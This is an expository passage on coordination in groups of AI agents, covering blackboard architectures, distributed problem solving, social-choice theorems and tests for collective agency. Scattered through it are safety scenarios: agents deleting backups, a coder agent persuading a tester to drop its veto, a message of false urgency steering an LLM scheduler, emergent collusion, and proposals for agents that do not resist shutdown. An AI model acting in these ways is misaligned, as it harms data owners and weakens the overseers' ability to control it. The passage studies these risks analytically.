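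This is an early version of the comparison that Fan and colleagues now propose for groups of language-model agents, and here the group did worse. Erman and colleagues attribute part of HARPY's lead to better rules about how words run together and to more tuning, but they also accept that once people understand a problem well enough to write a specific method for it, the flexibility of a blackboard may no longer justify its drawbacks.

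### A blackboard for strategy

Hearsay-II's strategy was hard to inspect because it was spread across a priority formula, settings chosen from training runs and a few policy modules. Barbara Hayes-Roth, who had already adapted the design to planning a day's errands, proposed a remedy in 1985 with BB1, a system that had a second blackboard for decisions about what to work on. Control knowledge sources posted these decisions, from a broad strategy down to the choice of the next action, and could revise or withdraw them as work went on.

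One of its applications, PROTEAN, worked out the shapes of proteins from laboratory measurements that limit how far apart their pieces can be. A sensible strategy is to place the long, rigid pieces first, because they restrict where everything else can go. In simplified form, BB1's scheduler gives an action *a* the priority

*p*(*a*) = Σ *w*ⱼ*r*ⱼ(*a*),

where *r*ⱼ(*a*) measures how well the action fits decision *j* on the control blackboard and *w*ⱼ is that decision's weight. Suppose "place long pieces" has a weight of 3 and "prefer cheap steps" a weight of 1. Placing a long piece fits the two decisions at 1 and 0.2, which gives 3.2, while placing a short piece fits them at 0 and 1, which gives 1. Once the long pieces are in position, a control knowledge source withdraws the first decision, and cheap steps take priority.

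The formula resembles Rosenblatt's weighted vote, but the system can change the weights while it runs. Hayes-Roth (1987), in *Integrating Diverse Reasoning Methods in the BB1 Blackboard Control Architecture*, used PROTEAN to show that one system could combine planning ahead, seizing opportunities as they arose, and working backwards from a goal. BB1 could also explain an action by citing the decision it served and the strategy behind that decision.

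BB1's explicit strategy makes it easier to tell what the group is pursuing than in a robot whose goal is implicit in its wiring. But because the system can rewrite that strategy, a faulty control knowledge source can redirect every other module. BB1's explanations also stop at the strategy. It can show that it placed a long piece because the strategy called for it, but the control blackboard holds no independent record of what people wanted to check the strategy against.

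### Several machines with partial views

A scheduler can serve the whole system only if it has information about all of it, which is impossible when several computers each have their own sensors and the links between them are slow. In *Trends in Cooperative Distributed Problem Solving*, Durfee, Lesser and Corkill describe the field that grew up around this difficulty. It studies loosely connected networks of problem solvers, or *nodes*, that can each do sophisticated work alone but must cooperate on problems that no single node can solve.

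Victor Lesser and Lee Erman had run three copies of Hearsay-II on overlapping parts of a recording. In 1981 Lesser and Daniel Corkill named the general approach the *functionally accurate, cooperative* system. Its nodes work with incomplete or wrong data and exchange tentative results, whereas a computer in a conventional distributed program waits for complete and correct data before it goes on. Many of the tentative results would be mistaken, but the final answer could still be right, because mistakes tend not to fit with what neighbouring nodes have found.

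Reid Smith's *contract net*, published in 1980, is a protocol for deciding which node does which task. A node with a task to hand out, called the manager, announces the task, the qualifications required, what a bid should contain and a deadline. Free nodes compare the announcements they have received and bid on those that suit them. The manager awards the contract to the best bidder, which can split the task further and become a manager itself. The manager and the bidders therefore both have a choice, whereas today an orchestrator usually just assigns work to a subagent.

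The contract net finds a suitable node for each task but does not check that the tasks together achieve the assigned goal, so it would not catch a planner's careless split of the work. In a large network, a small task can also attract hundreds of bids that take longer to send and read than the task would take to do. Smith therefore allowed managers to approach likely contractors directly.

### Tracking vehicles and measuring coherence

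Lesser, Corkill and their colleagues at the University of Massachusetts built the Distributed Vehicle Monitoring Testbed in the early 1980s to compare ways of coordinating nodes. It simulated vehicles crossing an area full of acoustic sensors. Each node ran a blackboard system similar to Hearsay-II, received signals from part of the area and attempted to identify which vehicles had passed and where. The nodes had to produce one map together. The experimenters could add false signals, make the knowledge sources more or less accurate, and change which nodes communicated with each other.

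These researchers called a network *coherent* when the nodes' activities made sense given the network's overall goal. Nodes in a coherent network don't repeat one another's work, sit idle while others are overloaded, or send messages that help nobody. Lesser and Corkill gave three conditions for coherence: some node must cover each necessary part of the problem, the nodes must interact so that the parts can be combined, and all of this must fit within the available computing and communication. The first condition failed in the story of the lost backups, where each agent assumed that another had checked the volumes.

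The experimenters mainly measured how much simulated time the network took to find the correct tracks and how many hypotheses the nodes sent. They knew the correct tracks because they had created the vehicles. The testbed could also compute what perfect knowledge sources would have produced from the same data, which let the experimenters judge how good a node's intermediate results were.

Coherence in this sense already includes alignment, because it is scored against the assigned goal. A network that efficiently tracked nonexistent vehicles would score badly. This test is stricter than asking only whether a group's actions fit some consistent goal, but it depends on having the right score. If the score were the monthly bill, the agents that deleted every unread backup would look highly coherent. Durfee's *Distributed Problem Solving and Planning* instead uses group coherence to mean that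 agents "need to want to work together", and treats competence as a separate requirement. The testbed's nodes met the coherence requirement by design, so the experiments on them mostly concern competence.

Even nodes with a common goal could mislead one another. A node with noisy data might form a convincing but false track early and send it to its neighbours, which then spent time looking for the rest of it. The researchers called this *distraction*. It got worse when nodes followed every outside request, while nodes that ignored all requests duplicated work. The researchers therefore gave each node a role, such as an area to concentrate on, but let strong evidence of the node's own outweigh that role.

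Communication helped nodes coordinate, but it also loaded the network. If each of *n* nodes sends *h* hypotheses to all the others, the network carries *hn*(*n* − 1) messages. With 20 hypotheses each, four nodes send 240 messages and 40 nodes send 31,200. Durfee, Lesser and Corkill compared several rules for deciding when a node should send a result. A node that sends everything keeps its neighbours up to date but also passes on its mistakes and half-finished work. A node that waits until it can't improve a result any further sends much less, but its neighbours may have needed the information earlier. As a compromise, a node could send an early partial result that could guide its neighbours, then send only the finished result.

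In 1987 the three researchers reported simulations that went beyond fixed roles. They gave each node a planner that worked out a sequence of steps instead of choosing one step at a time, and then let the nodes exchange short summaries of their plans. Both changes helped nodes avoid duplicating work, though planning and exchanging summaries took time and required extra messages.

The summaries became the basis of *partial global planning*. Suppose node A is following a vehicle heading towards node B's area. B has a strong signal in its far corner and a faint one along its border with A, and on its own it would start with the strong one. Each node sends the other a list of the main steps of its plan, with estimated times. B compares A's list with its own data and finds that the faint signal may come from A's vehicle. It then forms a plan that covers both nodes' work on that vehicle, moves the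 border data up its own list and uses A's track to help interpret it. The plan is global because it spans more than one node, and partial because it need not cover the whole network.

Plans made this way don't always agree. Durfee and Lesser, in *Using Partial Global Plans to Coordinate Distributed Problem Solvers*, accept that the nodes' models of one another may be incomplete, out of date and inconsistent, because messages take time and conditions change. Nodes agree on a common plan where they can. Otherwise each acts on its own version, which can still lead to satisfactory cooperation. Nodes also tolerate small departures from the timetable, because announcing every delay would trigger replanning that would do more harm than the delay.

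This is evidence that a group can pursue one goal even when no member has a complete or even correct account of what the group is doing. It is not evidence that a common goal will emerge, because the programmers had given every node the same one. *Designing a Family of Coordination Algorithms* (Decker and Lesser, 1995) starts from the finding that no single organisation or coordination mechanism is best for all environments. It breaks partial global planning into separate mechanisms, each a response to a particular feature of the situation, so that designers can combine the ones a task needs.

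Later theorists gave the problem a firmer mathematical basis. In one framework, the decentralised Markov decision process, agents with partial views choose actions to maximise a single shared reward. In 2014 Lesser and Corkill argued that this work, though very important, overlooks coordination behaviour that experimenters had observed since the field's early years, and they challenged theorists to explain it. By using a shared reward, the framework also assumes that the group has one goal.

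### Blackboards for language models

Blackboards returned in 2025 as a way to connect language-model agents. *Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture* (2025) describes LbMAS, a system whose agents have no memories of their own and communicate only by reading and writing on the blackboard. The agents include a planner, a critic and experts created for the question. A conflict-resolver looks for contradictory messages and names the agents involved, a cleaner removes messages that are no longer useful, and a decider judges whether the group can answer. Another language model acts as the scheduler, choosing who acts next based on the question, the blackboard and descriptions of the agents' abilities. On tests of common sense, reasoning and mathematics, LbMAS had the best average score among the systems compared and used relatively few tokens.

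In 2025, Alireza Salemi and colleagues reported larger gains on tasks that involve finding and analysing data scattered across many files. A main agent posts a request on the blackboard, and agents that each look after some of the files volunteer if they can help, much as nodes bid in a contract net. The main agent therefore doesn't need to know in advance what each helper has. The design completed 13 to 57 percent more tasks than the best alternative. Like the LbMAS tests, these experiments used questions with known answers, so they don't test how a group handles unwritten limits.

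These systems copy the shared store most faithfully. *The Blackboard Is Back* (2026), an engineer's post on tianpan.co, calls the scheduler "the part everyone forgets". LbMAS has a scheduler, but its priorities are no longer set by a formula. In Hearsay-II, a hypothesis could affect the scheduler only through properties such as its rating and length. A language model that schedules other agents reads their messages, so a message that presents the next step as urgent may change which agent acts.

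*ARIADNE* (2026), which writes programs for coding competitions, brings back more explicit control. It combines a blackboard with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores a tree of possible choices and spends more effort on branches that have scored well so far. This suits programs because a computer can run and test them.

Communication overhead has returned in a new form. Posting a message on a shared blackboard takes few tokens, but every agent that acts has to read what is there. If each turn adds *L* tokens and the next agent reads the whole blackboard, the agents read *LT*(*T* − 1)/2 tokens over *T* turns. With 200-token messages, they write 10,000 tokens over 50 turns and read 245,000, and doubling the number of turns roughly quadruples the reading. A cleaner can reduce the reading by removing messages, but it has to judge what the group will no longer need. If it removes "some of these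 volumes may hold backups" as a stray remark, later agents lose that information, just as they would if a subagent had left it out of a summary.

Distraction is also likely to return, and may be harder to correct. Hearsay-II could recover from a false "Reddy" because grammar and sound are different kinds of evidence, so an error in one was unlikely to recur in the other. Agents that run on the same language model may share a mistaken belief, and then their agreement adds little evidence. Their ratings are also harder to compare. HWIM, a speech system from the same research programme as Hearsay-II, used each module's record on test data to put the ratings on a common scale before combining them. When one agent writes that it is "fairly confident" and another that it is "almost certain", there is no such record to show whether the second is more likely to be right.

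## When many preferences can be combined into one

When nobody can put the agents' ratings on a common scale, a group can still choose between each pair of options by majority vote. But even if every agent's preferences are consistent, the majority may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Economists and philosophers have worked out which other ways of combining preferences have similar faults, and what a group has to give up to avoid them.

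### A vote that goes in circles

Suppose three subagents have to choose one of three server designs for the company. One ranks designs only by speed, one only by cost, and one only by safety, measured by the hours of work a crash would destroy.

| Design | Response time | Monthly cost | Work lost in a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 seconds | $900 | 4 hours |
| B | 0.2 seconds | $500 | 24 hours |
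| C | 0.3 seconds | $700 | 1 hour |

The speed subagent ranks the designs A, B, C from best to worst. The cost subagent ranks them B, C, A, and the safety subagent C, A, B. A majority therefore prefers A to B (speed and safety), B to C (speed and cost), and C to A (cost and safety). The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785.

A group that adopts every change a majority supports will move from B to A, from A to C and from C back to B, paying a fee each time. If it holds only two votes, with the winner of the first facing the remaining option, the order of the votes decides the result. C wins if the first vote is A against B, A wins if it is B against C, and B wins if it is C against A. An orchestrator that chooses the order can therefore produce any of the three results, even without a vote of its own.

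### Arrow's theorem

Majority voting might simply be a bad method. But in 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that every method of turning individual rankings into a group ranking violates at least one of five conditions, if there are three or more options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains them in detail. In plain words, they are:

- The method works for any rankings the members might have.
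- It always produces a ranking from better to worse, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- If every member prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- No member is a dictator, whose preferences always become the group's whatever the others prefer.
- The group's ranking of any two options depends only on how the members rank those two.

Majority voting violates the ban on cycles. The Borda count avoids cycles by giving each option points for its place in each ranking. In the server example, with two points for first place and one for second, every design gets three points. If a new measurement then shows that B is faster than A, the speed subagent ranks B first and A second. A drops to two points while C keeps three, so the group now ranks C above A, although no subagent has changed how it ranks A against C. This violates the last condition. It also lets a subagent influence the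 choice between A and C by misreporting how it ranks B.

How much the theorem limits a real group depends on whether the group needs all five conditions. With three members and three options, a method that works for any rankings has to handle 2,197 combinations, because each member can rank the options in 13 ways if ties are allowed. A group whose members mostly agree may never produce a combination that causes a cycle. A method can also use the strength of preferences as well as their order. Arrow left strength out because he saw no meaningful way to compare it between people. The theorem did not apply to Rosenblatt's vehicle because its modules gave scores that a designer had made comparable.

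Weakening the ban on cycles offers only limited help. Suppose a group's ties no longer have to be transitive, so that it may tie A with B and B with C but still prefer A to C. Allan Gibbard showed that the only rules that then meet the other conditions are oligarchies, including dictatorships, which are oligarchies with one member. In an oligarchy, the group prefers one option to another whenever all the oligarchs do, and each oligarch can veto any group preference that goes against its own.

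### Three judges and a contract

Groups also have to combine judgements of fact, and these must fit together logically. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) uses a case from legal theory in which three judges decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. The defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract (*p*) and the defendant broke it (*q*).

| | *p*: valid contract | *q*: contract broken | *p and q*: liable |
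|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 2 | no | yes | no |
| Judge 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Every judge is consistent, but the majority accepts *p*, accepts *q* and rejects *p and q*. This happens because different majorities support *p* and *q*, and only Judge 3 belongs to both.

List and Pettit proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. They showed that no rule can work for any consistent judgements the members might hold, treat all members alike, treat all propositions alike, and always give the group a complete and consistent set of judgements that includes everything it implies.

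The case of three judges shows why. If a rule treats all judges alike and all propositions alike, only the number of supporters matters. In the contract case, *p*, *q* and "not both *p* and *q*" each have two supporters. If two are enough, the court accepts all three, which is a contradiction. If two are too few, the court rejects all three, but rejecting "not both *p* and *q*" means accepting both *p* and *q*, which it has also rejected. So to answer every question consistently, this court has to overrule a majority on the contract, the breach or the liability.

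*Aggregating sets of judgments: two impossibility results compared* examines this theorem alongside Arrow's. The two are related, but neither is a trivial corollary of the other.

Suppose the company's agents may delete a storage volume only if nobody uses it and a copy exists elsewhere. The planner thinks the volume is unused but doubts that a copy exists. The coder has found a copy but thinks somebody uses the volume. The tester accepts both claims. If the orchestrator has the agents vote on each claim and draws the conclusion itself, it deletes the volume. If it has them vote on deletion, it keeps the volume. Reasoning from majority premises can even lead a group to adopt a policy that every member opposes. In another of List and Pettit's examples, three workers each vote against giving up a pay rise to fund a safety device, yet majorities support each of the three premises that would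 justify the sacrifice.

Reasoning from premises keeps a group consistent as long as the members agree on which questions count as premises. A group can also give one member the authority to settle conflicts, or demand more than a simple majority. If there are *k* questions and the group accepts an answer only when more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of the members support it, the accepted answers can't contradict one another. Fewer than 1/*k* of the members reject any accepted answer, so the dissenters on all the accepted answers together make up less than the whole group. At least one member therefore accepts every answer that the group accepts, and that member's own answers are consistent. However, many questions stay open under this rule. In the contract case *k* is 3, so the court would need all three votes for any finding and would reach none. Such a rule would be a sensible default for deletions,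 but List and Pettit warn that a group that acts only on broad agreement will usually get nothing done.

The same problem arises when a group votes on related questions at different times. In their example, a political party announces in January that it will cut taxes and in June that it will spend more on defence. By September it has to decide whether to cut other spending. Agents that work for weeks and record their decisions will face many questions that earlier votes have already answered by implication.

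### Harsanyi's weighted sum

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi got a more encouraging result using preferences over gambles. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) explains how to use gambles to express preferences as numbers. The speed subagent's best design, A, is assigned a utility of 1, and its worst, C, a utility of 0. If the subagent is indifferent between getting B for certain and a gamble with a 60 percent chance of A and a 40 percent chance of C, then B has a utility of 0.6. An *expected-utility maximiser* ranks gambles by multiplying the utility of each outcome by its probability and adding the products.

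Harsanyi assumed that every member is an expected-utility maximiser and that the group is one too. He also assumed that the group respects unanimity, so if one gamble is at least as good as another for every member and better for some member, the group prefers it. It follows that the group's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities:

*U*(*x*) = *w*₁*u*₁(*x*) + *w*₂*u*₂(*x*) + … + *w*ₙ*u*ₙ(*x*), with every weight above zero.

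A coin toss shows why the utilities are added. Suppose one subagent rates designs on cost and another rates them on safety, and write (0.6, 0.8) for a design rated 0.6 on cost and 0.8 on safety. The first gamble gives (0.6, 0.8) on heads and (0, 0) on tails. The second gives (0.6, 0) on heads and (0, 0.8) on tails. The cost subagent expects 0.3 from either gamble and the safety subagent expects 0.4 from either, so both are indifferent and the group must be too. If the group assigns a utility of 0 to the worst outcome, (0, 0), then its utility for (0.6, 0.8) must equal its utility for (0.6, 0) plus its utility for (0, 0.8).

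Applied to the three server designs, the theorem allows utilities such as these, which keep the rankings that produced the cycle:

| Design | Speed | Cost | Safety | Total with equal weights | Total with safety counted three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 3.4 |
| B | 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| C | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 3.5 |

Equal weights favour A, counting safety three times favours C, and counting cost twice would favour B, with 2.6 points against 2.0 for C and 1.8 for A. The group's preferences are consistent in each case, with no cycle, but the weights determine which option it pursues.

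The weights come from the group's own preferences. To find the weight of cost by Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's method, one would take an outcome that is best for the cost subagent and worst for the others, then find the gamble between "best for everyone" and "worst for everyone" that the group considers equally good. If that gamble has a 30 percent chance of the best outcome, cost's weight is 0.3. But this works only if the group already has consistent preferences over such gambles. The theorem describes the form a group's goal must take if the group has one and respects unanimity, but it doesn't give a designer a way to find the right weights from the members alone.

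It also supplies no common unit. Greaves explains in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that multiplying a member's utilities by any positive number, or adding a constant, changes none of that member's preferences. Multiplying the cost subagent's utilities by ten would not change its choices, but it would make B the winner. Harsanyi accepts in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (2008) that nobody can add different people's utilities unless they are in the same units. He thinks people can estimate the conversion, much as someone with a spare concert ticket judges which friend would enjoy the concert most. There is probably nothing comparable to estimate for a cost subagent and a safety subagent. The company has to decide how much speed is worth an hour of lost work, and that decision is part of the assigned goal.

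Much of the debate that Greaves reviews is about whether such utilities measure human well-being, which has no bearing on whether a group is consistent. She also reports a more relevant objection from Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont, who argue that a group should defer to its members' tastes but has no reason to defer to their factual beliefs. Suppose a new hosting company is either cheap and fragile or expensive and secure. The cost subagent gains 1 if the company is cheap and loses 2 if it is expensive, and the safety subagent gains 1 if it is secure and loses 2 if it is fragile. The cost subagent has read only the price list and is 90 percent sure that the company is cheap. The safety subagent has read only a security report and is 90 percent sure that it is secure. Each expects to gain 0.7, so they agree to the move, but in either case one of them will gain 1 and the other will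 lose 2. Agents with separate context windows can easily end up in this position, and a group that followed their unanimous choice would then make a mistake that shared information would have prevented.

### Committees with vetoes

A group without Harsanyi's single ranking can still be rational. John Wentworth argues in *Why Subagents?* (2019) that a system can refuse to rank some options and still avoid the losses that people associate with inconsistency. His example is a two-member committee that chooses a pizza and must agree unanimously to any change. One member likes pepperoni and the other likes mushrooms. They won't trade a pizza with one of these toppings for a pizza with the other, but they would both accept a pizza with both toppings.

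Such a committee has *incomplete preferences*, meaning that for some pairs of options it neither prefers one nor regards them as equally good. If each of the three server subagents has a veto, the group keeps whichever design it starts with, because every change makes at least one subagent worse off. No single utility function describes these choices. The group won't switch from A to B or from B to A, so a utility function would have to rank them equally. The group would replace A with a version that costs $890 instead of $900, so the function would have to rank that version above both A and B. But a group that has B still refuses the cheaper version of A, because the cost subagent would lose $390 a month.

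The group is nevertheless safe from exploitation. It accepts a trade only if no subagent ends up worse off, so no series of trades can leave any of them worse off than at the start. The majority voters can keep paying for trades that return them to where they began, until they run out of money. Wentworth shows that a committee with vetoes can represent any preferences over a finite set of options, as long as they contain no cycles, though it may need many members. He leaves open whether the result extends to choices under uncertainty.

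In Gibbard's terms, this committee is an oligarchy that includes every member. Its weakness is that it preserves the starting point, however bad. If the coder has already deleted the backups and can veto restoring them, the tester's veto cannot bring them back. A designer who gives every agent a veto should choose the starting point as carefully as they choose the agents.

### Contracts between subagents

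Vetoes protect a group from sure losses but can make it miss sure gains. In *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* (2023), Nate Soares imagines a market with two members, Alice and Bob. Someone offers them two trades. In the first, Alice loses one pepper and Bob gains two mushrooms. In the second, Alice gains three peppers and Bob loses two mushrooms. Alice vetoes the first and Bob vetoes the second. If they accepted both, they would gain two peppers overall and lose no mushrooms, and Alice could give Bob one of the peppers. Soares thinks intelligent agents who value resources would see this and make the deal.

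They may not even need to pay each other. Suppose Alice and Bob know that a coin flip will decide which of two offers they get. In one, Alice gains a million dollars and Bob loses a dollar. In the other, Bob gains the million and Alice loses the dollar. If each has a veto, whoever would lose the dollar will block the offer. If they agree before the flip to accept either offer, each can expect to gain $499,999.50.

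After this agreement, the pair acts as if it valued a dollar for Alice and a dollar for Bob equally. The contract has filled a gap in their preferences with a weighted sum of the kind Harsanyi described, and its terms set the weights. Soares concedes that the members' utility functions don't determine those terms, and that the members also need some idea of what each considers fair. Two equally capable groups with the same subagents could therefore end up with different goals.

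The rival programmers in Anthropic's experiment made something close to such a contract when they agreed to a performance contest. Each gave up its power to block the others in return for a chance of winning, and the losers kept to the agreement. Contracts like this require a way for the parties to communicate, which language-model agents usually have, and some reason to honour the agreement once the outcome is known.

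Soares reports that Wentworth did not think the dialogue misrepresented him in any important way. Wentworth's character accepts that the argument has somewhat changed his mind, but points out that the pancreas and the thalamus will not start trading energy on the side. He still expects systems that merely avoid exploitation to be a better model of most people than agents with a utility function. Soares agrees that many existing systems miss sure gains. They disagree about how much anyone can learn from such systems about very capable ones.

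### Will capable systems become coherent?

A common argument in AI safety holds that advanced systems will become expected-utility maximisers because anything else leaves them open to exploitation. Elliott Thornley replies in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that no theorem supports this. The theorem usually cited, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, shows that an agent's preferences fit expected-utility maximisation exactly when they satisfy four axioms, including completeness, but it does not address exploitation.

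Thornley considers someone who cannot rank a Fabergé egg against a lost wedding album, even when a dollar is added to either one. This person could swap an egg and a dollar for the album, then swap the album for an egg alone, and end up a dollar poorer. But their preferences don't require them to make both swaps. Thornley proposes a simple policy of never choosing anything worse than an option one has already turned down. An agent that follows this policy can leave some options unranked without ending up worse off in this way. He shows that if the agent also knows which trades are coming and can plan ahead, following the policy never requires it to act against any of its preferences.

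This answers the worry about sure losses, but Soares's argument concerns missed gains. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, by Petersen, addresses both with a rule that makes an agent compare whole plans instead of single steps. Under such a rule, Alice and Bob could accept both pepper trades because the complete plan benefits them both. An agent that looks far enough ahead may therefore get the gains from a contract without ranking every option against every other. But it has to foresee the offers, which is harder during a long real task, such as running a company's servers for a month, than in a thought experiment.

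Others doubt that the ideal describes any real intelligence. In *Contra "Strong Coherence"* (2023), the pseudonymous writer DragonGod defines a strongly coherent system as one whose decisions are well described as maximising a single fixed utility function. Humans and other animals don't fit this description, because they seem to have many values, such as play, friendship and fear, which influence decisions in some contexts and not in others. DragonGod expects the same of systems trained by deep learning, but calls the post low-confidence speculation and asks for experiments to test whether systems become more coherent as they grow.

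The replies to the post take a range of intermediate positions. One commenter expects an agent's different values to stop interfering with one another over time, but not to merge into one utility function, because merging would conflict with the agent's existing values. Another accepts that humans are not strongly coherent but thinks they will build successors that are. A third adds that even a mind with changeable values could deliberately build a maximiser. DragonGod answers that engineers don't know how to design such a system directly and can only search for one through training.

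A more modest argument is that long, complicated jobs favour systems that keep to one aim for as long as the job lasts. A group that kept reversing its decisions, for example, would never have finished the 88-hour proof about fluid motion. This seems right, but it supports coherence only within a single job. The same agents might show no common aim in the next job, or they might pursue an aim that fits the part of the job being measured and ignores the rest.

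The dispute matters in practice because some researchers want to keep the gaps in agents' preferences. In *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), Thornley proposes training agents to have incomplete preferences so that they remain useful but don't resist being switched off. An agent with no preference between an early shutdown and a late one has no reason to use resources to delay it. If Soares is right about contracts, such a gap might not last in a group whose members can all gain by agreeing to remove it.

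### When preferences change during the work

All these results assume members with definite preferences, which language-model agents may lack. A single model can choose A over B, B over C and C over A when asked about each pair separately. Three copies that all choose this way would be unanimous on every pair, so any voting rule that respects unanimity would produce the same cycle.

Agents also change their rankings when they read one another's messages, which can remove cycles by bringing the members closer together. This works well in a case List and Pettit describe, where the members can line up so that the supporters of each proposition all stand on one side of its opponents. If the number of members is odd, the majority's judgements are those of the member in the middle and are therefore consistent. But agreement can also come from copying. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia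 of Philosophy, a committee member called Zelig adopts the preferences of whoever sits closest. On a committee of three, Zelig is always in the majority, so he counts as a dictator in Arrow's technical sense although he leads nobody. A compliant language model could copy another agent in the same way, and the group would look united while that agent's opinion counted twice.

The contract theorem carries over most easily because it needs only yes-or-no answers, which agents can write down. List and Pettit assume that each member is consistent, which they note is often untrue in practice. But dropping the assumption doesn't avoid the theorem's conclusion, because a rule would then have to handle more combinations of answers.

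Harsanyi's result is much more fragile, because it requires fixed utilities and weights. Suppose the orchestrator weighs the three subagents equally on Monday, reads a persuasive message about costs on Tuesday, and reads a report of a crash on Wednesday. It could choose A, then B, then C. It would be maximising a weighted sum each day, but over the three days it would behave like the majority voters. Vetoes can fail in a similar way unless the permission software enforces them, because the coder, for example, might talk the tester out of using its veto.

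Wentworth's treatment of history offers a way to describe such shifts as consistent, but it can also hide real inconsistency. He imagines someone who prefers New York to Boston after arriving from Washington, and Boston to New York after arriving from Philadelphia. These preferences are consistent if "New York from Washington" and "New York from Philadelphia" count as different states. The messages in a group's log can distinguish states in the same way as the traveller's route. But the log grows with every message, so a group that returns to its old servers after three paid moves is never in exactly the same state as before, and by this standard it has not gone in a circle. Anyone testing such a group for consistency has to decide first which differences count. For the company, those would be the bill, the speed of the site and the safety of the data, and on all three the group is back where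 it began, after paying for three moves.

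## Tests for whether a group behaves as a single agent

A group can make consistent choices without being one agent, and researchers disagree about how readily a collection of AI systems would become one. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that a collection of services can provide general capability without becoming an agent with aims of its own. Each service performs a bounded task, such as translating a text or planning a route, and when people need a new service, other services help develop it.

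Drexler called the case for treating a collection of AI services as one agent "extraordinarily weak". There is no standard way to add up the services' utilities, and individually rational services can reach an outcome that is worse for all of them than some alternative. A client can also ask one service to criticise another's proposal, and modelling the two as one agent would leave this out. Designers can prevent collusion by using fixed functions, which are programs that turn an input into an output and cannot negotiate or adapt to another agent's purpose.

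The point about collusion is weaker now that groups often consist of language-model agents that can negotiate, as the rival programmers in Anthropic's experiment did. Drexler himself thought the unintended emergence of agent-like behaviour "must be a real concern". People can combine services into an agent, and evolution has produced powerful agents from simpler systems.

Hammond, Chan, Clifton and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, list this possibility as a risk and call it *emergent agency*. Their main example is a termite colony. It would be odd to say that a single termite has the goal of building a mound, but ascribing that goal to the colony predicts its behaviour very well. They distinguish emergent capabilities from emergent goals. Three narrow programs that plan research, predict the properties of molecules and synthesise chemicals might together have the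 emergent capability to design dangerous compounds that none could design alone. Moderation bots on a social network might have an emergent goal if each bot only raised engagement or filtered out unwanted posts but together they steadily pushed users' political views in one direction.

Hammond and colleagues call collective agency among advanced AI agents quite speculative, and in early 2025 they knew of no example of it. Examples are hard to identify partly because, without a test, two observers could watch the same moderation bots for months and still disagree about whether the bots had a common goal.

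### What a crowd lacks

Franklin and Rachman (2026), in *Q&A*, interviewed the philosopher Christian List, who with Philip Pettit proved the theorem about inconsistent judges. List holds that any agent must represent its environment, have goals and be able to act in pursuit of them. These three conditions match the definition of a group agent.

A crowd moving through a square fails these tests because, as a group, it has no representation of the square and no destination, although it may form orderly lanes that nobody planned. If someone closes an exit, each person looks for another way out, but the crowd has no plan to revise. A company can pass because its staff act on its accounts, reports and targets. List regards such organisations as the first artificial agents, and counts the Roman Catholic Church among the oldest that survive.

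List also describes a case of competence without agency. In the 1990s the political scientist Nicholas Miller used whole classes' multiple-choice exams to score an imaginary extra student, whose answer to each question was the most common answer in the class. This student scored far higher than the average real student. Majority voting can improve accuracy in this way. For example, if three people answer a question with two options, each is right 70 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 78.4 percent of the time. But the imaginary student is only a way of counting answers and has no goals. A group of language-model agents that outperforms its members on a test may likewise not be a single agent.

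The three conditions are harder to apply to borderline cases. A thermostat arguably meets them all. Herbert, a robot that collected soda cans, hardly represented its surroundings, yet observers thought it was planning. If only the orchestrator's context window contains the assigned goal, it is unclear whether the goal belongs to the group or to the orchestrator. One way to avoid these puzzles is to judge the group only by its behavior.

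### Two models, one intervention

In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) compare two models of a group to test whether treating it as one agent predicts what it does.

1. The detailed model has a variable for each member's decision and for each relevant fact about the world. Every variable has a *mechanism*, the rule that produces it. A member's mechanism is its policy, which can change when other mechanisms change.
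2. In the simpler model, one agent with a stated goal stands in for several members. In every situation it adopts the policy that serves this goal best.
3. A translation links the two. It specifies which variables correspond, and which change in the members' circumstances counts as which change in the single agent's.
4. The investigator makes a change in the detailed model and lets the members respond, then makes the corresponding change in the simpler model. After translation, both must give the same outcomes with the same probabilities.

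The match has to hold for every change that the translation covers, and also when nobody changes anything.

Jørgensen and colleagues apply the test to an *actor-critic* system, a common design for programs that learn from a numerical reward. The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring and is scored only on accuracy. The actor picks the action with the highest prediction. Neither part maximises the actual reward. The critic would score just as well by accurately predicting low rewards, and the actor would meet its goal of a high prediction even if the critic overestimated the reward.

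Suppose the system controls a robot that can turn left or right. Turning left takes it to the kitchen 70 percent of the time and turning right does so 20 percent of the time. Otherwise it ends up in the hall. The chance of a reward is 0.9 in the kitchen and 0.1 in the hall. The most accurate predictions are then

left: 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66  and  right: 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26,

so the actor turns left. Now someone swaps the rewards of the two rooms. Once the critic has adjusted, it predicts 0.34 for left and 0.74 for right, and the actor turns right. A single agent that maximised reward would have made the same choice both times. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the match holds for every combination of these probabilities, so the pair counts as one agent whose goal is the reward.

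This explains why the actor and the critic together have an incentive to influence which room the robot reaches, even though neither seems to have one when examined separately. A safety review that checked them one at a time would miss that incentive.

The translation covers changes to the rooms and the rewards but not to the critic, because the simpler model has no critic. If someone rigged the critic to always favour left, the actor would follow it, and the pair would stop maximising reward. So the test identifies the goal the group has when its internal parts are working normally. The test also compares behaviour after every part has adjusted to the others, and a group of language-model agents may finish its job before that happens.

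### A shared goal is not enough

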